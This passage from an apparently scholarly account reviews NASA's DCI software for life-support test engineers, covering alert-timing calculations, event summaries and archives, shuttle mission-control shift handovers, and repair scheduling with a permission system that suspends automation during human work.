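Personal preferences were still useful. The 2002 design allowed for a person's preferred means of being informed, such as sound, graphics or email, and a person could be interested in events that his role did not require him to see. If a preference takes the form of an additional notice specification, the combination rule already provides much of the protection for organisational notices. The added specification can add a channel or make a notice more prominent, but it cannot make an organisational notice less prominent. It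 therefore cannot help an engineer who is getting too many notices.

In their 2002 article on life-support control, Schreckenghost and colleagues recognised that software also needs to judge when and how intrusively to interrupt someone, given the person's other tasks. They planned an Interruption Handling Service for this, but it was not yet working in the 2003 prototype and is not among the capabilities they listed in 2005. The deployed rules could detect whether the Prime was logged in, but they did not calculate how much an interruption would disrupt his other tasks.

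### Weighing delay against interruption

A group at Microsoft Research had already proposed a way to make that calculation. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, treated an alert as a decision under uncertainty, with email as their main example. An alert is worth sending when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected cost of the interruption. In their notation:

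**NEVA = EVTA − ECA**

The system should send an alert when the alert's net expected value (NEVA) is positive. EVTA is the expected value of transmitting the alert, and ECA is the expected cost of alerting.

To find the ECA, the system considers the states of attention the user might be in, such as writing, travelling or sitting in a meeting. It multiplies the cost of this kind of alert in each state by the probability of that state, and adds the results. The probabilities come from a Bayesian network, which updates its estimates as it receives evidence such as the user's calendar, the time of day, keyboard and mouse activity, the program in use and the sound level in the office.

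The EVTA depends on how quickly delay causes losses and on when the user would have seen the message anyway. The system first estimates the probability that the message belongs to each of several classes of criticality, each with its own rate of loss. The average of those rates, weighted by their probabilities, is the message's expected criticality. Horvitz and colleagues also estimate the inspection interval, which is the time between one unprompted look at new messages and the next. If losses build up at a constant rate, their formula reduces to:

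**EVTA = expected criticality × expected time until the user would next look**

This example for a life-support engineer uses invented values for harm. The PPS stops at 02:00. There is a 90% chance that the stop is minor and does 1 point of harm an hour, and a 10% chance that it is serious and does 31. The expected criticality is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31, or 4 points an hour. The Prime would normally look at the system at 07:00, five hours later, so an immediate page is worth 5 × 4, or 20 points.

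There is also a 90% chance that he is asleep, in which case a page carries a penalty of 15 points, and a 10% chance that he is awake, in which case the penalty is 5. The expected penalty is 14 points and the net value is 6, so the system should page him. If he were going to look at 05:00 instead, the page would be worth only 12 points and the net value would be −2, so the system should wait.

The same method can group messages. Several notices in one alert may interrupt the user only slightly more than one notice would, so their combined value can justify an interruption that none of them justifies alone. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up their separate values can overestimate the total when the messages concern the same subject. This would often happen in a water system, where notices that four subsystems have entered their safe states may all describe one broken link.

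### What the two approaches need, and where they can fail

The calculation needs far more information than DCI's rules do, and much of it is hard to obtain. Horvitz and colleagues trained their criticality classifier on about 1,500 emails. In one check, one of them scored 200 messages that had arrived over three days, and his scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's. This is encouraging for email, but it relies on one person's judgement of the kind of mail he or a colleague receives, and it tests only the estimate of criticality. The more advanced prototype, which used NEVA to decide on alerts, relied on a network that the researchers had built by hand, and they were still working out how to assess the cost of interruption.

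DCI had far fewer than 1,500 examples to learn from, because faults such as a loss of communication were rare. Engineers who understood the hardware could write a rule for such a fault before it ever happened.

A constant rate of loss would also be a poor model for some life-support faults. For example, a stopped feed pump does little harm for the five or six hours that the microbes can survive, and then destroys the colony. A page may prevent very little damage if the Prime is going to check in three hours anyway and can restart the pump at once, but it can save the colony if he isn't going to check for seven. Horvitz and colleagues accept that the loss from delay can be nonlinear, but their simplified formula and the validation both assume a constant rate.

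The inspection interval is also hard to estimate because the alerting system can change it. The Prime stopped his regular checks once he had DCI to contact him. An estimate based on his old habits would put his next check too early and so undervalue a page. The system would have to keep measuring how often he checked and adjust its estimate.

Neither a rule nor the formula guarantees that an alert arrives, but the formula treats the user as informed from the moment the alert is sent. A page that fails to arrive doesn't interrupt anyone, so a dead battery reduces both the benefit and the disruption, and sending the page may still be the right choice. The error occurs if the software then treats the message as read. It can safely stop trying to reach the engineer only after it receives an acknowledgement.

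The formula also treats each user separately, but the value of waking the Backup depends on whether the Prime has responded. The system could therefore wake all three engineers for one fault, or none of them if each calculation assumed that someone else would probably handle it. Schreckenghost and colleagues drew a similar contrast between DCI and earlier notification research, which served individuals without considering their place in a group. Assigning roles settles in advance who gets the first call, even if waking that person would be the most disruptive choice.

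DCI's rules depended mainly on having the right roles, a correct event category and an earlier decision about what each role should receive. When a rule sent a notice to the wrong person, the engineers could inspect the rule and correct it, and Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote that notification worked reliably only after they had tuned the specifications. But a fixed rule handles a fault the same way whether it will cause damage in ten minutes or ten hours, unless the rule's author has written a test for the difference or the detector has set a different urgency.

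Too many notices can defeat either method. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, a paper on software that helps people supervise teams of agents, warns that users under stress will quickly discard an aid that alerts them every second. It proposes using the "value of an alert" to determine whether a warning flashes on a screen or sounds aloud. This value can be high even when the information itself has little value, perhaps because the alert redirects the user's attention to something already known. The paper also suggests raising the tolerances, or postponing some kinds of alert, when the user is under heavy stress.

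A fixed rule to page the Prime seems better for a loss of communication that can halt a whole test, because the event is rare and a missed notice can do far more harm than a disturbed night. The calculation is more useful for the many lesser notices, whose timing can depend on what the engineer is doing. Notice of a finished tank of water can wait until breakfast, and DCI's deferred setting could already delay it that long without estimating what he was doing at 04:02.

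## Reconstructing what happened during an absence

A page might tell the Prime that the PPS has stopped. Before deciding what to do, he has to work out what happened first, how the control software responded and whether anything has changed since. He also has to catch up when nothing has been serious enough to page him, such as on a Monday morning or on his first day as Prime. *Situation awareness recovery* (St. John, 2006) describes a similar burden on people who monitor airspace. After an interruption, it takes them mental effort to recover their picture of the situation.

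### Schematics, tables and a trip to the laboratory

Before DCI, the engineer went from the schematics to the logged data and then, if necessary, to the laboratory, where he could get more information from the control software. He opened the tables of logged data only if the schematics made him suspect a problem. If a subsystem had stopped and restarted by itself between two checks, the schematics looked normal, so he had no reason to look at the logged data.

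Reading the tables also required a lot of local knowledge. The software might refer to a device as "v0102" when the engineers called it the blower valve. In the 1997 test, the team discovered that a flow controller's signals were reversed, so that 1 meant no flow and 0 meant flow. Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that the team wrote a control procedure that allowed for the reversal, to avoid reinstalling the controller. An engineer who didn't know about the reversal would have read a raw signal of 1 as flow when there was none.

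In their 2002 article, Schreckenghost and colleagues argued that software had to store short-lived information as it appeared, because the engineer was usually not there to see it. They wanted a summary to compare what the control software had planned with what it had done, link each action to its intended and actual effects, and use the engineers' own terms. They found they had to detect groups of state changes and label them as operating modes, even though the control software did not need those labels.

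### The notice list and the archive

The notice icon on DCI's toolbar opened the Notice Viewer, which listed everything an engineer's liaison agent had passed to him. One tab showed notices about the hardware and its control software, another showed changes in his colleagues' locations, activities and roles, and a third showed messages from the agent. A fourth tab combined all three.

Each line gave the notice's subject and category, the time the agent received it, and where the engineer was at that time. A "P" meant that DCI had also paged him. Selecting a line opened the details, including the event's time, importance and urgency.

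A list of events that Schreckenghost and colleagues published in 2005 shows what an engineer could miss by checking only the schematics. DCI restarted and a water test began at about 6 pm on a Monday. The system shut down at 5:41 the next morning, when its feed tank was empty, and restarted at 7:04. An engineer who looked at the schematics at 11 pm and again at 8 am would have seen the system running both times and missed the 83-minute shutdown. The list recorded both the shutdown and the empty tank.

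The list showed notices in the order they were received, which could differ from the order of events. In the CERA replay, the link failed at 03:56, but CERA did not recognise the loss until 04:02. If another notice had arrived at 04:00 about an event at 03:59, it would have been listed before the loss, although the loss happened first. To find the correct order, the engineer would have had to open both notices and compare the times inside them.

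The Notice Viewer also held a limited number of notices, because the agent programs grew too large when they ran for days. For older ones, the engineer used the Event Logger, which loaded archived notices from a database or file. He could filter them by period, category or words in the subject line. He could also reverse a filter to hide matching notices, such as routine ones about finished tanks of water. Each archive had its own tab, so he could compare them.

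The archive was particularly useful after engineers changed roles, because its daily log files did not depend on anyone's role. An engineer who had been Backup the week before had received the Backup's notices, so his list could lack much of what DCI had sent to the Prime.

### From a summary to its data

An engineer reading a list of notices still has to work out which entries belong together. Some notices therefore had a button that opened the Situation Viewer, which showed a situation that CERA had recognised. The viewer arranged the events in a tree, with a few main steps at the top and the evidence for each step underneath. The tree could include both an action and its effect, such as a command to open a valve and the rise in flow that followed.

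At the bottom of the tree, the engineer could inspect the value that had triggered an event and see other readings from the same period as a plot, a table, or a set of minimum, maximum and average values. He no longer had to search the logs for the right few minutes, and he could check the summary against the readings if he doubted it.

The engineers also opened summaries of routine changes, such as a startup, to check that the PPS had gone through them correctly and on time.

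The stored readings covered the situation itself, but the cause of a fault may come earlier. In the replay demonstration, CERA began saving readings for its summary only when it detected the loss of communication, six minutes after the link had failed. An engineer would have needed the ordinary logs for anything before that. Schreckenghost and colleagues explained in 2004 that the team also reduced the logging rate in quiet periods of the PPS test to keep the files small. The minutes before a sudden fault are often quiet, so they could be recorded in the least detail.

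### The PPS shutdown of 17 November 2004

The most detailed published example is a safing of the PPS on the afternoon of 17 November 2004. The event tree had three main steps:

| Step | Evidence in the tree | Time in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Air and water flow halted | The relay for the oxygen concentrator's feed pump went from on to off | 15:07 |
| Ultraviolet lamps confirmed off | The relays for all three lamps read zero | 15:08 |
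| Water pressure or air flow fell | The pressure of the incoming water was below 1.4 | 15:08 |

The first two steps rely on relays, which are electrically operated switches. A relay reading shows that the pump's switch was off but does not measure flow. The third step gives physical evidence that the shutdown worked, because pressure or air flow should fall once the equipment stops.

The published times for that third step do not agree. The tree puts the low water pressure at 15:08. The accompanying text, in NASA's scanned copy of the paper, says the pressure dropped below 1.4 at 15:00 and the air flow dropped below 200 about seven minutes later.

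The difference would affect the diagnosis. If the pressure fell at 15:08, after the pump stopped, the drop was probably a result of the shutdown. If it fell at 15:00, seven minutes before the pump stopped, the low pressure might have caused the shutdown.

Both times could be correct, because they may measure different things. The tree's condition is a reading below 1.4, and an in-order pattern ignores a step that comes too early. If the pressure had dropped at 15:00 and stayed low, CERA could have ignored the first low readings and accepted one at 15:08, after confirming that the lamps were off. But the air flow would then have been low since about 15:07, so either reading could have completed the pattern.

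A fall at 15:08 seems more likely. It fits the sequence that Schreckenghost and colleagues describe, in which the drop follows the lamps going off, and the "15:00" may just be a scanning error. The logs that Fitzgerald and colleagues replayed weakly support this. In two earlier stoppages, the PPS registered as stopped four or five minutes before it met the full conditions for its safe state, which included low pressure and low air flow. This suggests that at least one of those readings took several minutes to fall after a stop. An engineer with access to the Situation Viewer could have settled the matter by checking the plot to see when the pressure crossed 1.4.

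The tree records how the PPS shut down but not why, and Schreckenghost and colleagues do not give the reason. The cause may not have been a fault. A notice they reproduce from a different safing of the PPS rates both its importance and urgency as low.

### Events shown in grey

The Situation Viewer used black text for events that CERA had observed and grey for events in the definition that it had not observed. For example, if CERA had observed the pressure falling during a PPS safing, the air-flow alternative stayed on the screen in grey.

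Schreckenghost and colleagues say they left it there because it reminded the engineer of the other ways the system could behave and made similar situations easier to compare. If one shutdown ended with low pressure and the next with low air flow, the two trees had the same layout, so the engineer could see at once where they differed. The reminder helped people who handled the PPS one week in several and rarely saw it fail. *Situation views* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 2003) describes another such aid, in which the display reminded the operator how the software defined each event and what values to expect from the related measurements.

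Grey text could also mislead, because it meant only that CERA had not used an event to recognise the situation. On 17 November, the air flow did fall. If the pressure fell at 15:08, the air flow followed at about 15:15, when the pattern was already complete. The tree would therefore still have shown the air-flow event in grey, and an engineer could have wrongly concluded that the air flow had stayed normal.

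The engineer also could not count on grey text to reveal a missing step. In the developers' published recognisers, CERA signals a situation once its whole pattern is complete. If the first lamp never came on during a PPS startup, the startup pattern would not finish, so there might be no startup summary to show the lamp in grey. The engineer might receive a separate notice that the flows had started, but he would have to realise for himself that the rest had not followed.

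### Changes too slow to be events

Some important changes have no clear beginning. Filters wear out, new parts wear in, and sensors drift so gradually that each day looks much like the one before. An engineer who follows these changes can replace a part before it fails or adjust the control settings as the system's normal behaviour shifts.

For the PPS, CERA produced a daily performance summary, which Schreckenghost and colleagues were still evaluating in 2004. It contained:

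- the percentage change in the ion loading of the ion exchange beds, which shows how quickly they were filling with the impurities they removed
- the average power used to run the system
- the minimum and maximum total organic carbon, and the periods when it was high

The periods of high carbon show how long the water was poor, which the maximum cannot. A brief spike and six hours of high carbon can have the same maximum, but the six hours are much more likely to mean that the lamps are no longer working properly.

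The loading figure could help an engineer plan ahead. If the beds are 60% full and keep gaining 4 percentage points a day, they will be full in ten days. DCI already notified the Prime when the beds became less effective, but by then the water was getting worse. With the daily figures, he could prepare new beds in advance.

The condition "if nothing changes" is a problem because PPS tests lasted between 8 and 72 hours, and each one tried a different hardware configuration, such as a new mix of resins in the beds. On a day when the PPS ran for 8 hours, the beds might take up a third of what they would in 24, even though they were no better. A new resin could also change the rate. Software that extrapolated from the daily figures would have to account for how long the system had run, how much water it had processed and what was in the beds.

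Schreckenghost and colleagues identify this dependence on circumstances and the effects of a system's parts on one another as the two main obstacles to interpreting trends automatically. If organic carbon rises in the treated water, for example, a lamp may have failed, or the incoming water may contain more carbon than usual. A fall in power on the same day would point to the lamp, unless the PPS had also been stopped for part of the day. A person who knows about the stop can allow for it, but a program needs a record of the stop and a rule for using it.

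NASA's flight controllers had long judged trends by eye, using strip charts that plot a reading continuously over time. They could often predict, for instance, when an overheating engine would reach its limit. Automatic help with interpreting trends was a common request, but the daily summary only collected the figures, and engineers still had to interpret them.

### What the displays added to situation awareness

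In Endsley's terms, DCI helped most with perceiving what had happened. The notice list and archive preserved events that the schematics would no longer have shown by the next check. DCI could help only with events that somebody had defined, and the engineer's own list included only those that his role entitled him to receive.

The Situation Viewer helped the engineer understand what had happened by grouping events and linking them to their evidence. It could show, in order, that a pump had stopped, the lamps were off and the pressure had fallen. The engineer still had to decide whether the shutdown was routine and, if not, what had caused it.

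DCI helped much less with the third part, anticipating what comes next. An engineer could compare the latest readings with their expected values, extend a plot by eye, or use a familiar sequence to guess the next step. DCI came closest to making the prediction itself in the EDA, which could report the expected impact of a failure, such as rising carbon dioxide when the equipment that removes it has shut down. But the published example does not include how fast the gas will rise or when it will become dangerous.

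For someone at home, the time left to act is often the most urgent thing to know. If the pump feeding the biological water processor stops, the microbes have five or six hours, and the engineer needs to know how much of that time is left. DCI's displays could show him when the pump stopped, but he had to remember the deadline himself.

3T's planner scheduled procedures in advance, so the system already contained some of the information needed for prediction. In 2002 the group had wanted summaries to combine these predicted activities with completed ones, but the Situation Viewer they described three years later covers only past events. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, argue that displays built around real-time data lead supervisors in process control and military command to react to problems,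 and recommend building displays around trends instead.

There is little evidence of how well engineers understood the system with DCI's displays. The abstract of Thronesbery and Schreckenghost's 2003 paper describes what the software does and mentions no user test. The 2005 evaluation reports that after a year the control engineers relied on DCI to stay aware of the test, but it does not measure how quickly or accurately they could explain a past event. The group could have measured this by giving some engineers the old tables and others the Situation Viewer, then asking them all to explain the same night's logs. The engineers' reliance on DCI suggests that they found it useful. But they had also given up their regular checks, so they would have needed it even if they understood the system less well than before.

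## Bringing an incoming flight controller up to date

An engineer could see on DCI's displays that a pump had stopped, but he could not learn from them why a colleague had left it off or what was worrying her. In NASA's space shuttle mission control, also at Johnson Space Center, an incoming flight controller could ask about such things at each shift change, when he talked to the person who had just spent a shift watching the same system.

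Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, studied these conversations because nuclear plants, industrial plants and mission control were considering having fewer people on duty during normal operation. This works only if the people called in during an emergency can catch up quickly.

### Sixteen handovers on one mission

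The two researchers observed 16 handovers during STS-76, a shuttle flight in March 1996. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) later compared these observations with others from nuclear plants, a railroad dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. They report that the shuttle study included 67 hours of observation and covered five people who worked on the shuttle's mechanical systems. The observers took detailed handwritten notes on what people did and said.

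These controllers had a real fault to discuss. According to NASA's *STS-76 Mission Summary*, a leak developed during ascent in the hydraulic system powered by the third auxiliary power unit (APU). The leak stopped after the system shut down in orbit, and managers went ahead with a full-length mission. But the shuttle used hydraulics to steer and land, so the controllers had to consider whether to rely on that unit during the return to Earth.

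### A ten-minute conversation

Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998) describes how flight controllers checked in periodically while off duty to ask about their subsystems. At the start of a shift, the incoming controller read recent log entries and the flight plan, glanced at the displays and listened to the voice loops, the shared audio channels the teams used to talk to one another. The outgoing controller had already written a one-paragraph summary of their shift in the log.

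The two then talked face to face, typically for ten minutes according to Patterson and colleagues. Ohio State University puts it at roughly five minutes, perhaps counting only the most intense questioning. Either way, they talked for a small part of the hour when their shifts overlapped.

The update could be short because the incoming controller already knew so much. Five people took part in the 16 handovers, so they kept returning to a system they had recently left. A controller could ask "What's going on?" and the colleague could skip whatever had stayed the same. That question would have been hard for software to answer, because the answer depends on judging what the other person already knows and what would surprise them. Woods said at the time that a computer could report the current cabin pressure but not whether it had been fluctuating oddly.

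The incoming controllers asked 75 questions in the 16 handovers, or about five each time. They used most of these to open a topic, get more detail or confirm that they had understood. They used eight to check for errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Patterson and colleagues cite research showing that a person with a fresh perspective is more likely to notice when others have fixed on a wrong explanation, though they do not report how many errors these eight questions uncovered.

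Three supporting staff on the new shift also briefed the incoming controller, who then briefed the incoming Flight Director, the head of the control team. The outgoing shift listened to these briefings and could correct misunderstandings immediately. Nobody repeated information back to confirm it, and the topics followed no fixed order. The incoming controller took responsibility by starting to answer calls on the voice loop, while the outgoing controller stayed for the rest of the hour to watch for mistakes.

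### The leaking power unit

In one handover, the outgoing controller explained that an auxiliary power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during entry into the atmosphere, so that the shuttle would not rely on a potentially faulty system. The plan at the time was apparently to leave the unit on. The incoming controller now knew the reason for the recommendation and could argue for it if the team reconsidered the plan.

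Patterson and colleagues call this the outgoing team's "stance" on changes to plans. A controller who read only the flight plan would have known that the APU was to stay on, but not that the person responsible for it disagreed. If the Flight Director had asked for a recommendation an hour later, the new controller might have defended the plan or had to work through the question again.

Controllers passed on a stance in every mission-control handover the researchers observed, although no formal procedure required it. The researchers did not see this in the other three workplaces.

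In one exceptional case, a briefing was not enough, and the outgoing controller kept responsibility for several extra hours because the team had not yet diagnosed a problem with an APU, probably the same leak.

### What a missed update can cost

Patterson and Woods found that a missing update could leave a controller unprepared. Patterson and colleagues list seven possible costs from the shuttle research. The examples below apply them to the life-support tests and are mostly illustrations:

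| Cost of missing information | Example for a control engineer |
|---|---|
| A wrong or incomplete picture of the system | He thinks the PPS is running when it has stopped |
| Missing a significant event | He does not know that a subsystem stopped and restarted overnight |
| Being unprepared for the effects of an earlier event | He does not expect air in the ion exchange beds after a pump has run its tank dry |
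| Failing to anticipate what comes next | He does not realise that the feed tank will be empty by morning |
| Lacking knowledge needed for a task | He does not know that a flow controller's signals are reversed |
| Dropping or repeating work | He recalibrates a sensor that a colleague has just calibrated |
| Changing a goal or plan without good reason | He restarts equipment that a colleague stopped deliberately |

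DCI could help with the first two problems by recording events. The last two depend more on knowing what other people have done and why, and the Prime sometimes had to phone the Coordinator to find out.

### Calling people in when trouble starts

Faults make people harder to brief when they most need a briefing. As a fault spreads, the people dealing with it have more data to watch, more explanations to consider and more colleagues to inform. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) calls this growth in demands escalation.

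Their example is a hydraulic leak on a shuttle mission. They do not name the mission, but the leak and the planned docking with the Mir space station match STS-76. Several minutes after launch, a controller noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid. The first decision was whether to abort the ascent, and a quick calculation showed the leak was below the abort limit. The controllers told the Flight Director, and the team changed the order for shutting down the auxiliary power units (APUs) to learn more about the fault. Then controllers of other affected subsystems and the engineers who had designed the APUs contacted them for information. Meetings about the docking and the return to Earth followed, and more specialists came in to help. Each of them needed an explanation of what had happened, often from people who were already busy.

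Mission control reduced this burden by briefing people before anything went wrong. Two people were on call each day, for 12 hours each, and both had to take a daily 15-minute update. If a fault brought them in, they already knew the state of the mission and needed only the latest developments.

The control engineers partly gave up this kind of preparation when DCI replaced the Prime's regular checks. Notices about routine progress kept the Prime partly informed, but he could learn from a notice that a tank of water was finished without looking at any readings.

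A daily update like mission control's would have taken the Prime an hour and three-quarters a week. That seems little compared with the console hours the 1997 test needed. But nobody was at a console to brief him, so he would have had to prepare the update himself, ask the Coordinator for it or get it from software.

An engineer arriving late could also catch up more easily with the water system than with a shuttle launch. When the control software put a subsystem into its safe state, the fault usually stopped spreading, and an engineer who arrived an hour later could examine the halted equipment. The main exception was the biological water processor, because its microbes were perishable.

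Patterson and Woods's observations support briefing on-call staff in advance, but everyone on call had to take the daily updates, so the researchers had no comparison group that went without updates. The observations also cannot show how well a person would take over a system that nobody had been watching, because the people on call in mission control joined a team that had been at its consoles throughout.

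The study also covered only five people on one flight, and the leak may have given them more to discuss than usual. Woods said that one reason for studying mission control was that it already updated its staff very well, so it offers little evidence about organisations that do this badly. In their comparison, Patterson and colleagues did not measure how well any handover strategy worked. They looked for 21 strategies and found 19 in mission control, but they had drawn the list partly from the shuttle study.

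### Software that prepares a briefing

NASA wanted to use the shuttle research to design computers that could update staff during shift changes and emergencies. At Johnson, Jane Malin led a team working on software of this kind. The team's goals included smooth handovers between groups and between shifts (Malin, 2003, *Agent-Supported Mission Operations Teamwork*). Her team included Schreckenghost and Thronesbery, who also worked on DCI.

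The team built information assistants, programs that collected information and passed it to the people who needed it. The Intelligent Briefing and Response Assistant (IBRA) monitored incoming data and followed instructions that each linked a trigger to one or more actions, such as collecting more data, writing a log entry, preparing a report or notifying somebody. A specialist could create an instruction in an editor without help from a software developer, often by adapting a copy of an existing one.

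Malin's example is a nitrogen tank that has refilled several times in 24 hours, which suggests a leak. To test this, an operator refills the tank and IBRA tracks the fall in pressure:

1. At the start, IBRA records the time and pressure.
2. When the pressure reaches 190 pounds per square inch (psi), it calculates the rate of loss since the start, writes the result in the log and saves the new reading.
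3. When the pressure reaches 185 psi, it calculates the rate since the previous reading, and the test ends.

If the pressure took 12 hours to fall from 196 to 190 psi, IBRA would log a loss of 0.5 psi an hour. It could also report a leak if the rate was too high. In the example, the user adds a reading at 187 psi, by copying one of the instructions, to get a more precise result.

An engineer who took over halfway through the test would find the readings and rates in the log. He would still have to learn why his colleague had started the test and what she planned to do if the tank was leaking.

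The team's Console Logger could hold that information if she wrote it down. It stored each entry as a separate, time-stamped record and sorted selected entries by category into the sections of a handover report. Controllers could also search the log away from their consoles, which would have suited someone on call. Because people wrote many of the entries, the report could include a stance like the one on the leaking APU. The water system ran unattended for most of the day, so nobody was at a console then to write such entries.

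Patterson and colleagues recommended automatic logs as a supplement to conversation, not a replacement. The logs of the time did not highlight significant changes, unexpected events, unusual plans or urgent priorities. IBRA's triggers could pick out some significant changes, but only those a specialist had described in advance.

Even a good explanation can come at a bad time. Woods and Patterson describe earlier diagnostic programs that explained their conclusions only after finishing their analysis. By then, operators were dealing with new events and had to stop to compare the explanation with their other data, so they ignored the programs. The reports they cite for this pattern include one from 1991 by Malin, Schreckenghost, Woods and others. DCI avoided some of the problem by sending notices as it detected events and letting the engineer open the supporting data when he was ready.

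Malin's team had done only limited testing by October 2003. To find out what needed improving, the team had four flight controllers try the logger's functions and interviewed them. Malin states that this evaluation was not meant to compare the logger with other software, so it cannot show whether controllers missed less at a handover. The team also tried WorkIT, a tool for tracking issues and assigned actions, during an undersea training mission in June 2003. About ten people used it, and Malin reports that they found it reduced their workload. She bases this on a videotaped training session and on interviews and observations of three users during the mission. She describes demonstrations of IBRA with simulated life-support equipment but no separate test with users.

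DCI's developers later connected IBRA to their system and based part of the system's notice routing on VESPR, another rule-based program. Schreckenghost and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Malin, Molin and Thronesbery, *Managing and Instructing Information Assistants*, for both programs. They evaluated DCI in the PPS test but give no separate result for IBRA and do not say whether the control engineers used it to prepare a briefing.

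## Assigning the repair and transferring control

At a shift change in mission control, the outgoing controller stayed until the incoming one had settled in, but the control engineers had no such overlap. When DCI paged the Prime about a fault, he might be across town, the Backup might be in a meeting, and 3T might still be running some of the hardware. Someone had to go to the laboratory and repair the equipment without 3T undoing the work.

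DCI put the repair on one engineer's schedule and checked that he responded. The developers also designed a permission system that restricted the automation while a person working at the hardware took over part of its job. The engineers used the scheduling in the 2004–2005 water test, but the evidence for the permission system comes mostly from its design.

### A repair on the schedule

DCI's Activity Planner kept one plan for the whole team. When a person had to repair a fault, the planner added the task to the Prime's schedule in red. In the 2003 prototype that Martin and colleagues describe, the Prime's liaison agent first checked for an acknowledgement, then for evidence that he had started work, such as a change in his location or his answer to a direct question. The agent reported what it found to the planner.

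If the Prime did not respond in time, the planner gave the task to the Backup, and DCI notified them both. The Coordinator was next in line.

The agent had to do this tracking because people don't follow plans the way software does. 3T acknowledged every instruction and carried it out as soon as it could. A person may start a task without acknowledging it, finish it without telling anyone, and resent frequent questions about progress. With NASA's planning software for shuttle and station crews, people handled this problem by interpreting the output for the crew or managing paper schedules made from it. In DCI, a program converted the planner's output into a daily schedule for each engineer and converted information about their progress back into a form the planner could use.

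DCI inferred location from logins, so an engineer who began a repair without logging in at the laboratory could appear to have ignored the task. In 2004, Schreckenghost and colleagues were developing a way for people to correct such mistakes. If a person marked a task as unfinished, the planner would reschedule it immediately, unless DCI had already marked it complete, in which case the planner would wait until the end of the day. That delay would matter little for a routine job, but it could leave a fault unrepaired for hours.

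### Travel time and reassignment

The team learned during deployment that travel to the laboratory could take up to half the time needed for a repair task. A drill in March 2004 showed that their first estimates had allowed too little time for engineers coming from off-site offices.

Travel also limits how long DCI can wait before calling somebody else. Suppose a repair takes 90 minutes, including 45 minutes of travel, and the Prime has 30 minutes to respond. If he does not respond, the Backup cannot reach the hardware until at least 75 minutes after the first notice, or finish the repair until at least two hours after it. Cutting the wait to ten minutes would save 20 minutes, but DCI might then send the Backup while the Prime was already driving in. The right limit depends on how quickly the fault does damage and where both engineers are.

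Schreckenghost and colleagues also found that an engineer needed to know why a task had appeared on his schedule, so they included the task's name and some background, such as the fault or the Prime's failure to respond. The Backup could then tell that he was taking over a job nobody had acknowledged.

The team wanted engineers to be able to accept or refuse a repair by pager when they were in a meeting or a car. The 2004 account lists this both as a change already made and as work still under way, so it may not have been fully working then. A refusal would let the planner call the Backup without waiting for the time limit.

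On the day after a loss of communication, the planner sometimes put duplicate tasks on the engineers' schedules. While the team worked on a fix, the Coordinator manually triggered a new plan the next morning, which he could do remotely.

By then the team was considering assigning repairs to whoever was available when the fault occurred, instead of always starting with the Prime. This could save time when the Prime was far away and a colleague was next door to the laboratory. But engineers would no longer know in advance who would handle a fault, so each of them would have to stay ready all the time.

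### Seeing what colleagues were doing

The engineers could open a group display that showed each person's role, location and schedule. It was still being designed when the 2003 prototype was running, but the team used it in the Water Research Facility in 2004. A Backup who received a repair task could check whether the Prime had logged in at the laboratory, and the Prime could see whether the Coordinator was already working there.

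The display also kept a limited history of changes, such as a handover or a colleague's visit to the laboratory. Engineers had to look in the archive for older changes, as they did for older notices.

An early error in DCI could make the display show an engineer in the wrong place. If she had logged in at several locations, logging out moved her back to her previous login location. A Coordinator who logged in at the laboratory in the morning and at his office in the afternoon could have appeared to be back in the laboratory after logging out at the office. Unless the Prime telephoned to check, he might have dismissed a real fault as a side effect of the Coordinator's work. The team changed DCI so that logging out anywhere ended all of a person's sessions.

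### Why the automation has to step back

An engineer at the hardware could turn a valve or replace a part himself, or he could instruct 3T to carry out a procedure it would not otherwise have run at that time. In either case, 3T might respond to the results as if they were part of normal operation.

While an oxygen analyser is being calibrated, it sends high readings that do not describe the air in the chamber. If 3T acts on them, it starts the equipment that removes oxygen, although the chamber has no surplus, and the oxygen falls below an acceptable level. If the analyser is sampling a test gas instead of chamber air, its readings will stay high however little oxygen is left in the chamber.

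The engineer therefore has to take the analyser offline before starting. In the 1997 air test and the water test that followed, either a person or the software could do this while the rest of the automation kept running. Engineers could suspend anything from a single procedure to all automatic commands for a subsystem. They also suspended automation to protect people, for example to stop the software from injecting carbon dioxide while somebody was in the plant chamber.

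Switching off 3T completely would also have prevented these conflicts, but it would have stopped work unrelated to the sensor. Schreckenghost and colleagues add that it would have made returning to full automation harder.

3T kept monitoring the system while people controlled part of it. Schreckenghost and colleagues explained in 2002 that this let the software still detect conditions that called for a caution or warning, and keep track of changes that people made by hand. If 3T had stopped reading the sensors when an engineer closed a valve during a repair, 3T might resume work as though the valve were still open.

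While the oxygen analyser was offline for calibration, 3T could detect a real change in oxygen only if another sensor measured it. The engineer therefore had to keep the calibration short or monitor the oxygen level another way.

### Asking for permission

In the earlier tests, the engineers had to decide which parts of the automation to suspend. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes software that would make more of these decisions for them and also keep two people from interfering with each other. The software used a central authorisation manager and a helper program that shared 3T's models of the hardware and its procedures.

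The developers had not yet added oxygen calibration to this software, but the same steps would apply:

1. **Request.** The engineer asks through his liaison agent to calibrate the analyser. He requests the whole procedure, not each command in it.
2. **Effects.** The helper program works out which equipment the procedure will affect. It also compares the current settings with those the job needs, and finds that the analyser is still online.
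3. **Decision.** The authorisation manager checks whether somebody else already has permission to work on that equipment. If so, it refuses the request and lists the conflicts. Otherwise it grants permission.
4. **Preparation.** If the engineer wants to go ahead, 3T takes the analyser offline and suspends the response that would remove oxygen. If the preparation includes a manual step, the software asks the engineer to do it and waits for him to confirm, because many hand-operated devices have no sensor to show their position.
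5. **Work.** The software tells the engineer that the system is ready, and he calibrates the analyser. Its high readings no longer start the removal of oxygen.
6. **Release.** The engineer reports that he has finished. The software brings the analyser back online, restores the automatic response and makes the equipment available to others.

The manager refused a request only when it overlapped with a permission that someone else held. It did not refuse a request just because the current settings differed from the required ones. The analyser, for example, is supposed to be online before a calibration, and the preparation step changes that.

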